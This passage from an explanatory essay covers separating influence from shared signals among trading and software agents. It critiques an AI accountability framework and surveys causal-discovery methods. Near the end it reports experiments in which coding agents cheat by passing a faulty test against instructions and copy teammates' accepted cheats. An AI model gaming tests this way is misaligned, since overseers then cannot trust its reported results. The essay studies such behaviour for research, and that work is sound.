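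Timing could tell them apart, since the feed moves before F sells and the price moves after. A log that enters both in the same step loses that information, though, and real prices often do both jobs. Suppose that half of each price fall comes directly from the news, because dealers lower their quotes when they read it, and half comes from F's selling:

m(t) = 0.5 Z(t−1) + 0.5 f(t).

A forced extra unit from F then makes S sell 0.5 units more. A regression of S's sales on F's alone gives a coefficient of 0.9, because F's sales also reflect the news. Adding the price as a control changes the coefficient to 0. Controlling for the news but not the price gives the correct value, 0.5. To pick the right regression, the investigator has to start with a causal graph of the market that shows which variables F responds to and which ones F changes.

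### Exact copies and the reflection problem

The agents' errors, a nuisance up to now, also carry useful information. Suppose that F makes no errors, so f(t) always equals Z(t−1), and that we want to know whether S reads the feed or copies F. Both explanations imply the same sales at every step, as does any mixture of them, such as 30% copying and 70% reading. Even with both F and the feed on record, no regression can distinguish these explanations, however long the log is.

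The more closely an agent follows a public signal, the harder it is to assess, even if its copy of the signal is inexact. With an exact record of the news and 200 steps, we could estimate S's response to F with a standard error of about 0.07 if F's errors had a variance of 0.25. If the variance were 0.01, the standard error would be 0.35, and we would need 25 times as much data to regain the original precision.

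The economist Charles Manski studied a general version of this. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, the working paper behind his 1993 article, supposes that a person's behaviour y depends partly on the average behaviour of some reference group and partly on the person's own circumstances z:

y = β E(y | x) + γz + u.

Here x identifies the person's group, E(y | x) is that group's average behaviour, β is the strength of the social effect, and γ is the direct effect of z. The group's average depends on its members' behaviour, which depends on the average. Solving for the average gives E(y | x) = γ E(z | x) / (1 − β), provided β isn't 1.

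If everyone in a group has the same z, for example because they all read the same feed, each member's expected behaviour is γz / (1 − β), and the data can identify only the ratio γ / (1 − β). If agents sell one extra unit for each unit of bad news, γ might be 1 and β 0, both might be 0.5, or γ might be 0.1 and β 0.9. In the first case, restraining some agents would not affect the rest. In the last, nine-tenths of each agent's selling is a response to the others, so restraining some could lead many others to sell less.

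Manski called this the reflection problem, because the group's average reflects the behaviour it is supposed to explain. He showed that the social effect is also unidentifiable at the opposite extreme, when z is statistically independent of the group. Identifying it requires a moderate relation between z and the group, with some members of a group receiving different signals from others. A researcher who doesn't already know whom people respond to can't work it out from their behaviour, or even establish that they respond to anyone. Manski thought this was why the available data hadn't settled the long disagreement between economists and sociologists about how much social influence there is. Investigators of software agents may be better placed, since they can sometimes find out what each agent could see.

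### Agents that are alike before they interact

Manski's model has no time lags, and it concerns a group's average rather than links between particular members. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) show in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that even a log of who did what, and when, is not enough in general to separate the two.

The question here is whether behaviour spreads between friends. People tend to befriend those who resemble them, which sociologists call homophily. Suppose an unrecorded trait, such as a taste for risk, affects both whom people befriend and how they behave. Joey's past behaviour is a clue to Joey's trait. Since Joey and Ian are friends, Joey's trait is a clue to Ian's, and Ian's trait affects what Ian does next. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's future behaviour even if Joey doesn't influence him. Conditioning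 on Ian's past and everything else in the record doesn't remove this connection, and neither does assuming that the relationships are linear.

Shalizi and Thomas use the question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump because Joey inspired him, or because they became friends through a shared love of thrills. Or both might jump because they are on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940. Restraining Joey would tend to keep Ian on the bridge only in the first case. The hundred sellers are like people on the collapsing bridge. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding and describes both it and homophily, the second case, as nearly ubiquitous where contagion in social networks is concerned.

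Some researchers have tried to get around the problem by looking for asymmetry. In a study of obesity, Christakis and Fowler used cases where one person names another as a friend but isn't named back. If the named friend's past weight predicts the namer's weight better than the reverse, a shared cause such as a new fast-food restaurant seems unable to explain the difference, since it ought to affect both alike. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence between its members and still found the asymmetry. It can arise when the people named differ systematically from those who name them and the hidden trait affects behaviour differently across its range. Among the sellers, it takes only a one-step difference in reaction time to make every false link point the same way.

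### A shared model as a hidden common cause

An investigator might at least be able to obtain a news feed that the agents all acted on. Agents built on the same language model also share its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and often a prompt written by the same operator. Neither the weights nor the prompt appears in logs of messages between agents.

Shared weights don't change while the agents run, so they can't by themselves make the agents' behaviour rise and fall together. Instead, they make the agents respond in the same way to whatever does change. In the sellers' example, the errors e and u are no longer independent, because two copies of a model tend to misjudge a given news item in the same direction.

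Several studies have measured how similar models' errors are when the models have no contact. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran small open models separately on questions that invite common misconceptions. Errors correlated at 0.68 between runs of the same model and at 0.40 between different models. Ten agents whose errors correlate at 0.68 carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Preference optimization, a stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer, appears to be part of the cause. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

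If the sellers' errors are correlated to the same degree and the investigator has a perfect record of the news, the remaining G from F to S is −ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between their errors on the same item. G is then 0.62 for two agents on the same model and 0.17 for two on different models. The correlations come from questions about misconceptions rather than trades, and Begin and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of questions may inflate them. But the calculation shows that even a perfect record of the signal may not be enough to eliminate G.

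Buying models from different developers only partly protects against shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same developer agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even across developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies on 568 questions, though the answers to some of these questions may have leaked into the training data.

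Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a similar tendency in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision that a simple response to mispricing could explain. What was left was more strongly correlated between more capable models, while having the same developer made no significant difference. With only 21 pairs of models, that second result is weak. If N agents' leftover decisions each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, their mean has variance

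(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second, which sets a floor on the variance. In the experiment this floor was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model's decisions. Ross and colleagues then ran simulated markets in which all the agents read the same commentary, which wrongly described the asset as overvalued. When all the traders were language models, the price deviated from the true value five to seven times as much as in the baseline. The commentary was a common cause of the agents' decisions, and because their orders moved the price, the price was potentially a mediator in the same experiment.

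Agents can act alike because of a shared input that an investigator would not think to record. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of four agents to decide, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity that a third of them should join. Each prompt also contained a long random identifier irrelevant to the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol tended to treat the identifier as a number and to join if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When all four agents received the same identifier, 91% of groups were unanimous, against 19% expected from independent choices. When the prompts were identical but had no identifier, 39% were unanimous, close to the 33% expected. When agents with a shared identifier were told to choose randomly and independently, 61% of groups were still unanimous.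 An investigator who had every message and every headline, but not the identifier, would see four agents acting alike and have no obvious explanation except coordination.

Trading agents also behave alike in isolation. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from October 2026 in which 200 agents traded paper accounts at live market prices for seven trading days. Agents in some groups of ten could read each other's posts or notes, while agents in other groups were isolated. All fifty agents running on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSM, including the ten isolated ones. Five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second. Because paper orders don't move prices, the market could be a common cause of the agents' trades but not a mediator between agents.

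The same experiment gives a reason to be careful with agents' explanations of their actions. Every member of one Opus group adopted the same warning threshold for the bond market, and three said they had taken it from the group's message board. In another Opus group, nine of ten wrote down the same threshold, although no post in that group had mentioned it. The three may have been telling the truth, but their group might well have reached the same number without the board.

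Agents that act on the same signal can also influence each other. In two of the four model families Fayaz and colleagues tested, portfolios overlapped far more in most groups that could communicate than in the isolated group. For DeepSeek, the overlap was 30 to 40% in those groups and 14% in the isolated group. Agents can also influence each other through channels that the message log doesn't record. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents had access to a shared store but weren't told it was shared. In the main set of runs, when a listing showed an agent an entry written by another, the agent went on to read another agent's entry in 213 of 215 cases. An investigator who found no messages and attributed the agents' behavior to their common model would have missed the shared store as a mediator.

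When agents trade real money, both explanations are usually possible. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a cryptocurrency market in which 3,505 accounts ran on a single model. In one hour on 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token. Barton and colleagues call the behaviour "strongly social", but the agents shared a model and a market, and early purchases could also have attracted later ones through the price. In a second system run by the same company, the screen shown to agents probably affected their trades, since assets ranked just high enough to appear on a leaderboard attracted 1.75 times as many trades as those just below the cutoff.

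*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, however, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. Herding here means following what others have done, so the finding is compatible with all the correlations above, because agents that ignore each other can still act alike if they reason alike. The survey found no study that records coordination between firms' agents in a live market, so how much agents there follow each other, or act alike independently, remains unknown.

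### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Between Monday 6 and Thursday 9 August 2007, several of the most successful American hedge funds suffered record losses, although the stock market as a whole showed little sign of trouble. The losses were concentrated among funds that used computer models to buy some stocks and bet against others. According to press reports at the time, one Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by the 8th, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. On the 10th, these strategies recovered much of their losses.

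In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) propose that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Their sales moved prices against every fund with a similar portfolio. Some of those funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' positions, so they simulated portfolios built on five well-known measures, such as a company's ratio of book value to market value, and combined these with records of individual trades. The results suggest that the selling began in July, surged briefly on the morning of 1 August, and resumed heavily when the market opened on 6 August.

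On this account, the funds' similar models were a common cause of their trades, and the price was a mediator. A Granger test between two funds' trades that left out prices could have found a link only because both funds followed the same measures, while a test that included prices could have hidden the most important influence, the first seller's effect on everyone else. The distinction matters because selling more slowly might have spared the other funds if the first fund's sales set off the rest, but would have helped much less if outside events were pushing all the funds to sell anyway.

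Khandani and Lo stress that their evidence is indirect and their hypotheses speculative. In an earlier paper they wrote that some of the professionals involved knew what had happened, but by 2008 they thought that even those people may not have been fully aware of the wider situation in which they were trading.

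## An accountability system built on Granger tests

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes the Adaptive Accountability Framework, a system that intervenes while the agents are still running. It logs the agents' behaviour, watches for harmful patterns, estimates which agents are responsible, and penalises or restricts them. The system has to judge influence from the log as it grows, because it can't remove an agent and run the market again to see what changes. It also can't take time to look for missing records, as an investigator could after a crash.

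The conference paper only outlines the attribution step. Alqithami suggests drawing a graph of how agents influence each other, giving each agent a responsibility score, and tracing backwards through the log from a harmful event, but gives no formula for the score. The reported results are average rewards and inequality among 10 or 50 agents, so they can't show whether the scores identified the agents responsible. An extended version from December 2025 gives a formula and uses Granger tests to build the graph.

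### From log entry to penalty

At every step, each agent produces a short record containing the time, the agent's identity, its reward, and hashes of its observations and actions. A hash is a short string computed from data, and any change to the data gives a completely different string. The records go into a ledger that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

When a new event arrives, the framework compares it with the eight most recent events upstream of it and computes a Granger F-statistic for each. If the statistic exceeds a threshold, the framework draws an edge from the earlier event to the later one. The threshold rises with the step number t,

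h(t) = h₀ + √(2 ln t),

to stop false edges from piling up as the number of tests grows. With h₀ = 4.89, one of the values suggested, it is about 8.1 at step 200 and 10.1 at step one million.

An agent's responsibility for an event depends on the paths through this graph that lead from its actions to the event. Each path p counts for 0.8 to the power of its length |p|, and the scores are then scaled to sum to 1:

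ρᵢ(e) = (sum of 0.8^|p| over agent i's paths to e) / (the same sum over all agents' paths to e).

If one agent has a single path of one edge and another has a single path of three, their weights are 0.8 and 0.512, so their scores are 61% and 39%. The weights depend only on path length, so an edge that barely passed the test counts as much as one that passed by a wide margin.

A separate detector tracks a measure of harm, such as the inequality of the agents' rewards. It adds up how far the measure exceeds its normal level plus some slack, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. If inequality normally averages 0.10 and the slack is 0.02, a rise to 0.17 adds 0.05 per step and reaches a threshold of 0.5 after ten steps. After an alarm, the framework adds up each agent's responsibility over the last 25 steps and acts against the highest-scoring agents. It first reduces their rewards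 in proportion to their scores. It can then patch repeat offenders with a small program that blocks forbidden actions, and weaken communication links between suspected colluders.

The suggested measure of collusion is the highest mutual information between any two agents' actions, which is how much knowing one agent's actions reduces uncertainty about the other's. A shared signal can raise this measure without any collusion. Two fast sellers from the last section who have never communicated have a mutual information of 0.51 nats, because they read the same feed. If the variance of the news rises from 1 to 4, the figure rises to 1.08 nats, so more variable news could be mistaken for a cartel forming.

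### The scoring rule and the data behind it

The extended version also calls its scores "Shapley-style" and describes them as dividing blame by marginal contribution. But the Shapley value depends on how much the harm changes when an agent joins a group, and the path rule never adds or removes agents. Suppose two agents each have one edge leading to a loss, and one caused 90% of the loss and the other 10%. The path rule gives each half the blame, whereas their Shapley shares are 90% and 10%.

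The formal definition, the proofs and the penalty formula all use the path rule. It probably produced the reported rankings too, because the discussion of the results refers to a logged responsibility graph. But the described software also includes a tool for estimating Shapley values, so confirming this would require checking the public code.

It is also unclear what data the Granger tests could use. The hashes for selling 5 units and selling 6 units are unrelated, so a regression on hashed actions would be meaningless. At most, hashes can show that an agent repeated an action exactly. The only number in the ledger that reflects an agent's behaviour is its reward, so a test that used no other data would have to check whether one agent's past *rewards* predict another's.

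Rewards are a poor substitute for actions. In one of the test games, agents request units from a limited pool, and each agent's reward includes a bonus based on the average amount received. If the recorded rewards include this bonus, all the series in the ledger share a component, much as the sellers' trades all reflect the same news. If one agent's large request leaves less for the others, the effect occurs in the same step, where a Granger test can't detect it. A supervisor with access to the actions themselves, which the conference paper's log includes, could avoid these problems.

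### The experiments

The extended version reports 87,480 simulated runs of two games. One is the resource game just described, in which excessive requests count as violations. In the other, agents decide how much to contribute to a public good. The populations ranged from 10 to 100 agents, up to 10% of them planted adversaries, and a further set of runs used up to 500 agents. For comparison, the same kinds of agents also learned by proximal policy optimization, a standard trial-and-error method, with no accountability system.

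In 96% of the 324 settings, the framework reduced the share of interactions that violated a norm. The median reduction was 11.9%, and average welfare hardly changed. An earlier draft reported a fall from 0.48 to 0.07 over 360 configurations, but the later results are the better guide because they come from far more runs.

The benefit shrinks as the population grows. In the resource game without adversaries, the reduction was about 17% with 50 agents, 10% with 100, 6.2% with 200 and 1.5% with 500. With 5% adversaries, it was 9.3% with 200 agents and 4.1% with 500. This may be because each alarm leads to action against only a few agents, who make up a smaller share of a larger population.

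The extended version also reports runs with some parts of the framework switched off, to find out which parts mattered. The table gives the share of interactions in the resource game that were violations.

| Variant | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| full framework | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| patches only | 0.627 | 0.630 |
| reward penalties only | 0.754 | 0.708 |
| detection only | 0.754 | 0.706 |
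| no attribution | 0.754 | 0.706 |

Essentially all of the benefit comes from patches, and penalties alone produce none. Removing attribution also removes the benefit, but this is weak evidence that the responsibility scores identify the right agents, because without attribution there may have been nobody to patch. Even badly chosen patches would do some good, since a patched agent can't commit the violation, whether or not it had caused other agents' violations. A better test of the scores would be to compare them with patching the same number of agents at random, or patching those with the largest requests.

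The failure of penalties is awkward for the framework's main theorem, which is about penalties. It puts an upper limit on the long-run share of violations of

αH / (λH − g),

where α is the false-alarm rate, H is how many steps a penalty lasts, λ is the penalty per step, and g is the most an adversary can gain. With the suggested values of α = 0.05 and H = 25, the numerator is 1.25. The limit is therefore above 100%, and so tells us nothing, unless the total penalty exceeds the gain by more than 1.25. The proof also charges the whole penalty to the adversary, although the framework multiplies it by the agent's responsibility score. If 80 sellers shared responsibility for a crash equally, each would pay an eightieth of the penalty, which might not deter any of them.

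The experiments also tested a much simpler system, a fixed guard that blocks every forbidden action, whoever attempts it. It did better than the framework at preventing violations, since its violation rate is zero by construction. In the public-goods game it also produced higher welfare at every population size, for instance 1.56 against 1.34 with 50 agents. The guard requires someone to know in advance which actions to forbid, but so do the framework's patches. When the harm consists of recognisable bad actions, it may be possible to prevent it without attributing it to anyone.

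### Planted culprits and emergent harm

The most impressive result is that when 10% of the agents were adversaries, the agent with the highest responsibility score was an adversary 97% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess. The adversaries became active at step 200, and the median delay before an alarm was 71 steps, with the middle half of delays between 39 and 177. This is decent evidence that the framework can detect when a few agents start to misbehave and can usually identify one of them.

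However, the 97% counts only cases with a score. An agent has no score if the graph contains no path from its actions to the event, and the cases without scores may well be the harder ones. If scores were missing in 30% of runs, for example, the framework would have named an adversary first in only 68% of all runs. The figure also covers only the top-ranked agent, so it doesn't show whether the framework would find the other nine adversaries if there were ten among a hundred agents.

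Granger tests may not deserve the credit, either. In the earlier draft's runs, an adversary always requested the maximum amount. An agent whose requests never change can't Granger-cause anything through them, because a constant series adds nothing to a prediction. If the later adversaries behaved the same way, their high scores must have come from something else, such as the effect of everyone's requests on their rewards, and ranking agents by request size would have found them too.

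More importantly, planted adversaries pose a different problem from emergent harm. An adversary's own rule specifies the violation, so the scores can be compared with a right answer, whereas no seller's rule specifies the crash. Most interactions in the resource game were violations even without adversaries, which is closer to emergent harm, but those runs had no planted culprit to measure accuracy against.

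According to one theorem on false accusations, if there is no causal influence between agents, the probability that the framework ever draws an edge is at most e^(−h₀²/2), which is less than 1 in 100,000 for h₀ = 4.89. The proof has two faults. It treats the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … as equal to 1, although it grows without limit. It also gives the F-statistic only one degree of freedom in its denominator, which means roughly one observation to spare after fitting the regression. Such a statistic would exceed 4.89 by chance more than one time in ten. A longer window of data and a faster-rising threshold would probably fix both faults.

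They wouldn't fix the theorem's assumption that if one agent doesn't influence another, its past doesn't predict the other's behaviour. That assumption is false when the two agents share a signal. For a fast seller and a slow one who both read the news feed, a test with eight lags over 200 steps gives an F-statistic of about 41, against a threshold of 8.1. All 2,500 false links from fast sellers to slow ones would enter the graph.

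The false links have a large effect on the scores. Suppose that 40 fast and 40 slow agents sold on the day of the crash, and that the graph correctly links every sale to it. With no other edges, each seller's score would be 1.25%. With the false links, a slow seller has one path to the crash, with a weight of 0.8. A fast seller has that path plus 40 longer ones, each running through a slow seller and weighing 0.64, for a total of 26.4. Each fast seller therefore scores 2.4% and each slow seller 0.07%, so the fast sellers get 97% of the responsibility for a crash to which every sale contributed equally. Because the framework tests each event against only eight earlier ones, the real graph would have fewer edges, and some sellers might get no score because of their position in the log.

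The scaling adds to the problem because scores sum to 1 whenever the graph contains a path from any agent, however weak the evidence for it. The framework therefore can't return a result in which no particular agent was responsible. The ledger can record outside events such as news, but the scores would still assign 100% of the responsibility to agents even if the news explained nearly all of the selling. A further theorem shows that the scores stabilize as the ledger grows, even if up to a fifth of the records are missing, but false links caused by differences in reaction time also persist as the ledger grows.

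The framework's stated limitations mostly concern scale and realism. Alqithami notes that the experiments use a resource-sharing game of moderate size, and that hostile or very varied agents may require better detection. The extended version adds that the game leaves out the physical and legal constraints of real power grids. It also warns that scores may reflect differences in what agents can observe or compute, so auditors should check them for unfair patterns, and it recommends testing the framework against adversaries who fake causal links. Faking them would take very little skill among the hundred sellers. A fast seller that routinely waited one step before acting on the news would cut its score from 2.4% to 0.07%, although its sale would push the price down just as far.

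## Ways to separate influence from a shared signal

The 2,500 false links from fast sellers to slow ones remain even with a longer log or a stricter threshold. To separate influence from a shared signal, an investigator needs something that changed a fast agent's sales without changing the news. Methods differ mainly in where that change comes from. An investigator can look for one in the log, wait for an accident to cause one, or have an experimenter cause one.

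### Searching the log for hidden common causes

Fast Causal Inference (FCI) is an algorithm that infers a causal graph from data without assuming that the data include every common cause. It starts with a link between every pair of variables. It deletes a link if the two variables are independent, either on their own or when some set of other variables is held fixed. Then it infers what it can about the direction of the remaining links. *Comparison of strategies for scalable causal discovery of latent variable models* explains that hidden variables make the deletions harder. The set that must be held fixed to make two variables independent may include variables with no link to either, so the algorithm has to test more sets.

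The marks at the ends of each link show how much the data could determine about it. *Causal evidence for the primordiality of colours in trans-Neptunian objects*, which applies FCI to astronomy, defines them as follows.

| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X is a cause of Y |
| X ↔ Y | a hidden common cause affects both |
| X ○→ Y | Y does not cause X, but either of the above is possible |
| X ○–○ Y | X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or a hidden cause may affect both |

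For a fast agent F and a slow agent S, time order rules out S's later sale as a cause of F's earlier one, so the link between them starts as F ○→ S. To settle the circle, the algorithm needs a third variable that has a link to F's sale but none to S's. Suppose F tends to carry half of each step's selling over into the next:

f(t) = 0.5 f(t−1) + Z(t−1) + e(t).

F's last sale now depends on its sale two steps ago, which is unrelated to the news that S is about to act on. If S copies F's last sale with a coefficient of 0.8, each extra unit that F sold two steps ago is associated with 0.4 extra units sold by S now, and this association disappears when we hold F's last sale fixed. If S reads the feed instead, F's sale two steps ago is related to S's present sale only when we hold F's last sale fixed. So the algorithm can draw F → S in the first case and F ↔ S in the second.

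The sellers in the running example have no such habits. All hundred respond to each news item, and their responses correlate in ways that no combination of logged sales fully accounts for. Their responses to one item are also unrelated to their responses to any other. Every one of the 4,950 pairs therefore keeps its link, and no third variable is linked to only one member of a pair. Even with unlimited data, FCI would mark the 2,500 fast–slow pairs ○→ and the other 2,450 ○–○. Persistence in the news wouldn't help, because F's older sales would then correlate with S's as well. It is correct to leave the cause undetermined, and more useful than drawing a false arrow, but it doesn't help a regulator much.

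Persistence also weakens the tests that the algorithm relies on, since a series that changes slowly varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the link being tested. Gerhardus and Runge (2020), in *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders*, designed an algorithm called LPCMCI to address this. Once it has identified some causes of two variables, usually including their own pasts, it holds those causes fixed in later tests. They proved that if every independence test gave the right answer, LPCMCI would determine every mark that the data can determine. The proof assumes that the relationships stay the same over time and contain no cycles, and that two variables are independent only when the structure of the graph makes them so. The "exclusive or" agent described earlier violates the last assumption. Its sales are independent of each of its two influences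 separately, so the algorithm would delete both true links.

In their simulations, with 30% of the variables hidden, LPCMCI recovered considerably more of the true marks than a version of FCI for time series. The gain was over 40 percentage points for links within a step, but only about 10 for links from one step to a later one. Reiser's *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders* (2022) also found that LPCMCI did much better than guessing but was far from optimal, and that it struggled most with links across steps, the ones that matter for F and S. *Temporal Latent Variable Structural Causal Model for Causal Discovery under External Interferences* (2025) tested LPCMCI on brain-scan data with one hidden variable. It recovered 23% of the true links, and only 39% of the links it reported were correct.

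Recognising a hidden common cause as such is harder still. *FoundCause* (2026) tested FCI on benchmark datasets with 15% of the variables hidden, and FCI identified about 13% of the pairs that shared a hidden cause. Hiding variables hardly changed how often FCI reported a hidden cause, from 5.0% of all pairs to 5.4%.

Gerhardus and Runge also tried LPCMCI on three years of daily flow in three Bavarian rivers. The Iller joins the Danube above the measuring station at Dillingen, and the Isar joins it below, so of these two tributaries only the Iller can affect the flow there. Rain affects all three rivers, as the news feed affects all the sellers. At most settings, LPCMCI correctly drew an arrow from the Iller to the Danube, and it attributed the link between the Iller and the Isar to a hidden common cause. But at some settings it also drew an arrow from the Isar to the Danube at Dillingen,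 which wrongly showed the effect of shared rain as influence.

A hidden cause that reaches nearly every series is easier to detect, because it makes them all move together. *LUCID* (Fesanghary, 2026) uses this to choose between two corrections, depending on whether hidden causes seem to affect most series or only a few. On simulated data, it scored 0.60, compared with 0.41 for the best existing method, on a scale that combines missed and false links and has a maximum of 1. It would easily detect the sellers' news. However, when LUCID finds a cause this widespread, it rebuilds only the links within a step and keeps the links across steps that the underlying search produced, including any false ones from fast to slow sellers.

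### Accidents that reach one agent

Sometimes something outside the market changes what one agent does. Suppose F normally sells 2 units per step, but occasionally its connection fails for a step and it sells nothing. If S copied F with a coefficient of 0.8, S would sell 1.6 units fewer at the next step. S's sales have a standard deviation of about 1.1, so its average sales after eight outages would have a standard error of about 0.4, small enough to distinguish a drop of 1.6 from no drop. Random delays work similarly. If F sometimes receives the news late and S is following F, S should be late too.

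The comparison is valid only if the outages are unrelated to the news and affect S only through F. But bad news can overload a trading system, so F may fail on the same days that S sells most. Agents that run on the same model may also share a provider, in which case one outage stops both.

The staggered adoption of a new technology offers a similar opportunity on a larger scale. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers had detailed price data, because stations must report every price change to the authorities, but did not know which stations had adopted the software. Stations that chose to adopt it may also have differed from the rest in ways that affected their profits.

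The study identified adopters of algorithmic pricing by looking for sudden changes in a station's behaviour. Clark and Ershov's (2023) summary, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, lists four measures: how often the station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, how it reacted to oil prices, and how it reacted to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these measures fell within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

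They accounted for the stations' choice with an instrument, a variable that affects a station's margins only by affecting whether it adopts. Their instrument was the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for new technology without knowing the circumstances of each one. With this instrument, they estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. Only stations with local competitors saw an increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40%.

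These figures depend somewhat on the method. The 2021 working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues used three signs of adoption instead of four, classed 30% of stations as adopters, and estimated a 9% rise in margins. A co-author's talk, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), put the rise at 30% in small markets where all stations adopted. The finding that margins in small markets rise only with full adoption appears in every version and seems the most reliable. The instrument is more open to doubt, because a brand may have introduced the software together with a new pricing policy, and the estimate would then include the policy's effect. The working paper's alternative instrument, local broadband quality, gave similar but somewhat larger estimates, which a brand's pricing policy is less likely to explain.

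The study provides good evidence that adoption raises margins, but it doesn't show that any one station raised another's prices. In a market with two stations, neither one's adoption alone was enough to raise margins. Clark and Ershov also note that the data don't show which software each station used, so two adopters might have been running the same program. Some evidence suggests that the stations responded to each other. Where all of them had adopted, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. In the working paper, margins started to rise only about a year after the whole market had adopted, which is consistent with programs gradually learning that undercutting wasn't profitable.

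A change that reaches every agent at once is much less useful. From April 2026, Germany allowed petrol stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) compared margins at about 15,000 stations before and after the change, and The Peninsula (2026) reports that it estimated a rise of five to six cents a litre. But the rule began during an oil crisis and applied to every German station, which makes it harder to tell whether the rule caused the rise. The comparison also can't show whether the stations influenced each other, because the rule was itself a shared signal.

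### Assigning what agents see

In a real incident, the agents that encounter bad behaviour may be the ones already inclined towards it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up exploits from a message board they probably wouldn't have found unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have spread the cheating, or it may have mostly attracted cheaters. An experimenter can separate these explanations by controlling which agents see the exploits.

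*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments of this general kind. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. They were instructed not to write code aimed at passing particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore cheated. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and let agents read a record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected.

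In the main result, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures appear to come from teams whose members had written the record themselves over several rounds. If so, Vaid didn't assign which agents saw a cheat. Teammates worked on the same problem, and if it was easy to cheat on, an agent was more likely to see a cheat and also more likely to cheat without seeing one. The problem may therefore have been a common cause, like the sellers' news.

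Other experiments remove this ambiguity by planting the record. In one, Vaid gave agents records with zero, one, two or three accepted cheats, with 78 agents in each condition.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For gpt-5.6-luna, one cheat raised the rate by 52 percentage points. This effect is large, but well below the 90 points suggested by the headline comparison. Influence also depends on the agent that receives it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

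The 44% who cheated without seeing a cheat were probably responding to a shared signal, a sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents who read this sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who didn't read it. So one line in a shared prompt can produce many similar violations with no contact between agents.

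Vaid also varied the label on a cheat while keeping the code the same. Adding a line to the record to show that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%. Approval therefore matters, but most agents still copied the cheat, perhaps because it showed them how to pass.

The largest experiment placed agents in 12 networks of 256. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, one planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were honest. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison isn't randomised. Vaid assigned the type of network, the planted agents, and whether the honest ones posted warnings, but after the first round an agent's exposure depended on its neighbours' choices, and they were all working on the same problem. The problem clearly affected whether agents cheated, since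 none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second of the two problems, even though each network still had its planted cheater.

The first problem also suggests that the neighbour comparison overstates the spread. No one posted warnings on that problem, and 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. Only the planted cheater's six neighbours, about 3% of the live agents, should have seen a cheat by then. The others may have cheated because they saw honest teammates fail the faulty test. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents who saw six such failures cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record.

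The evidence for the effect of warnings does come from assigning networks to have warnings or not. After three rounds, 12% of agents cheated in networks with warnings and 30% in networks without. But agents in a network affect each other, so they aren't independent observations. Each percentage covers 764 agents but, judging by the numbers of live agents, only four networks.

### Measuring one agent at a time

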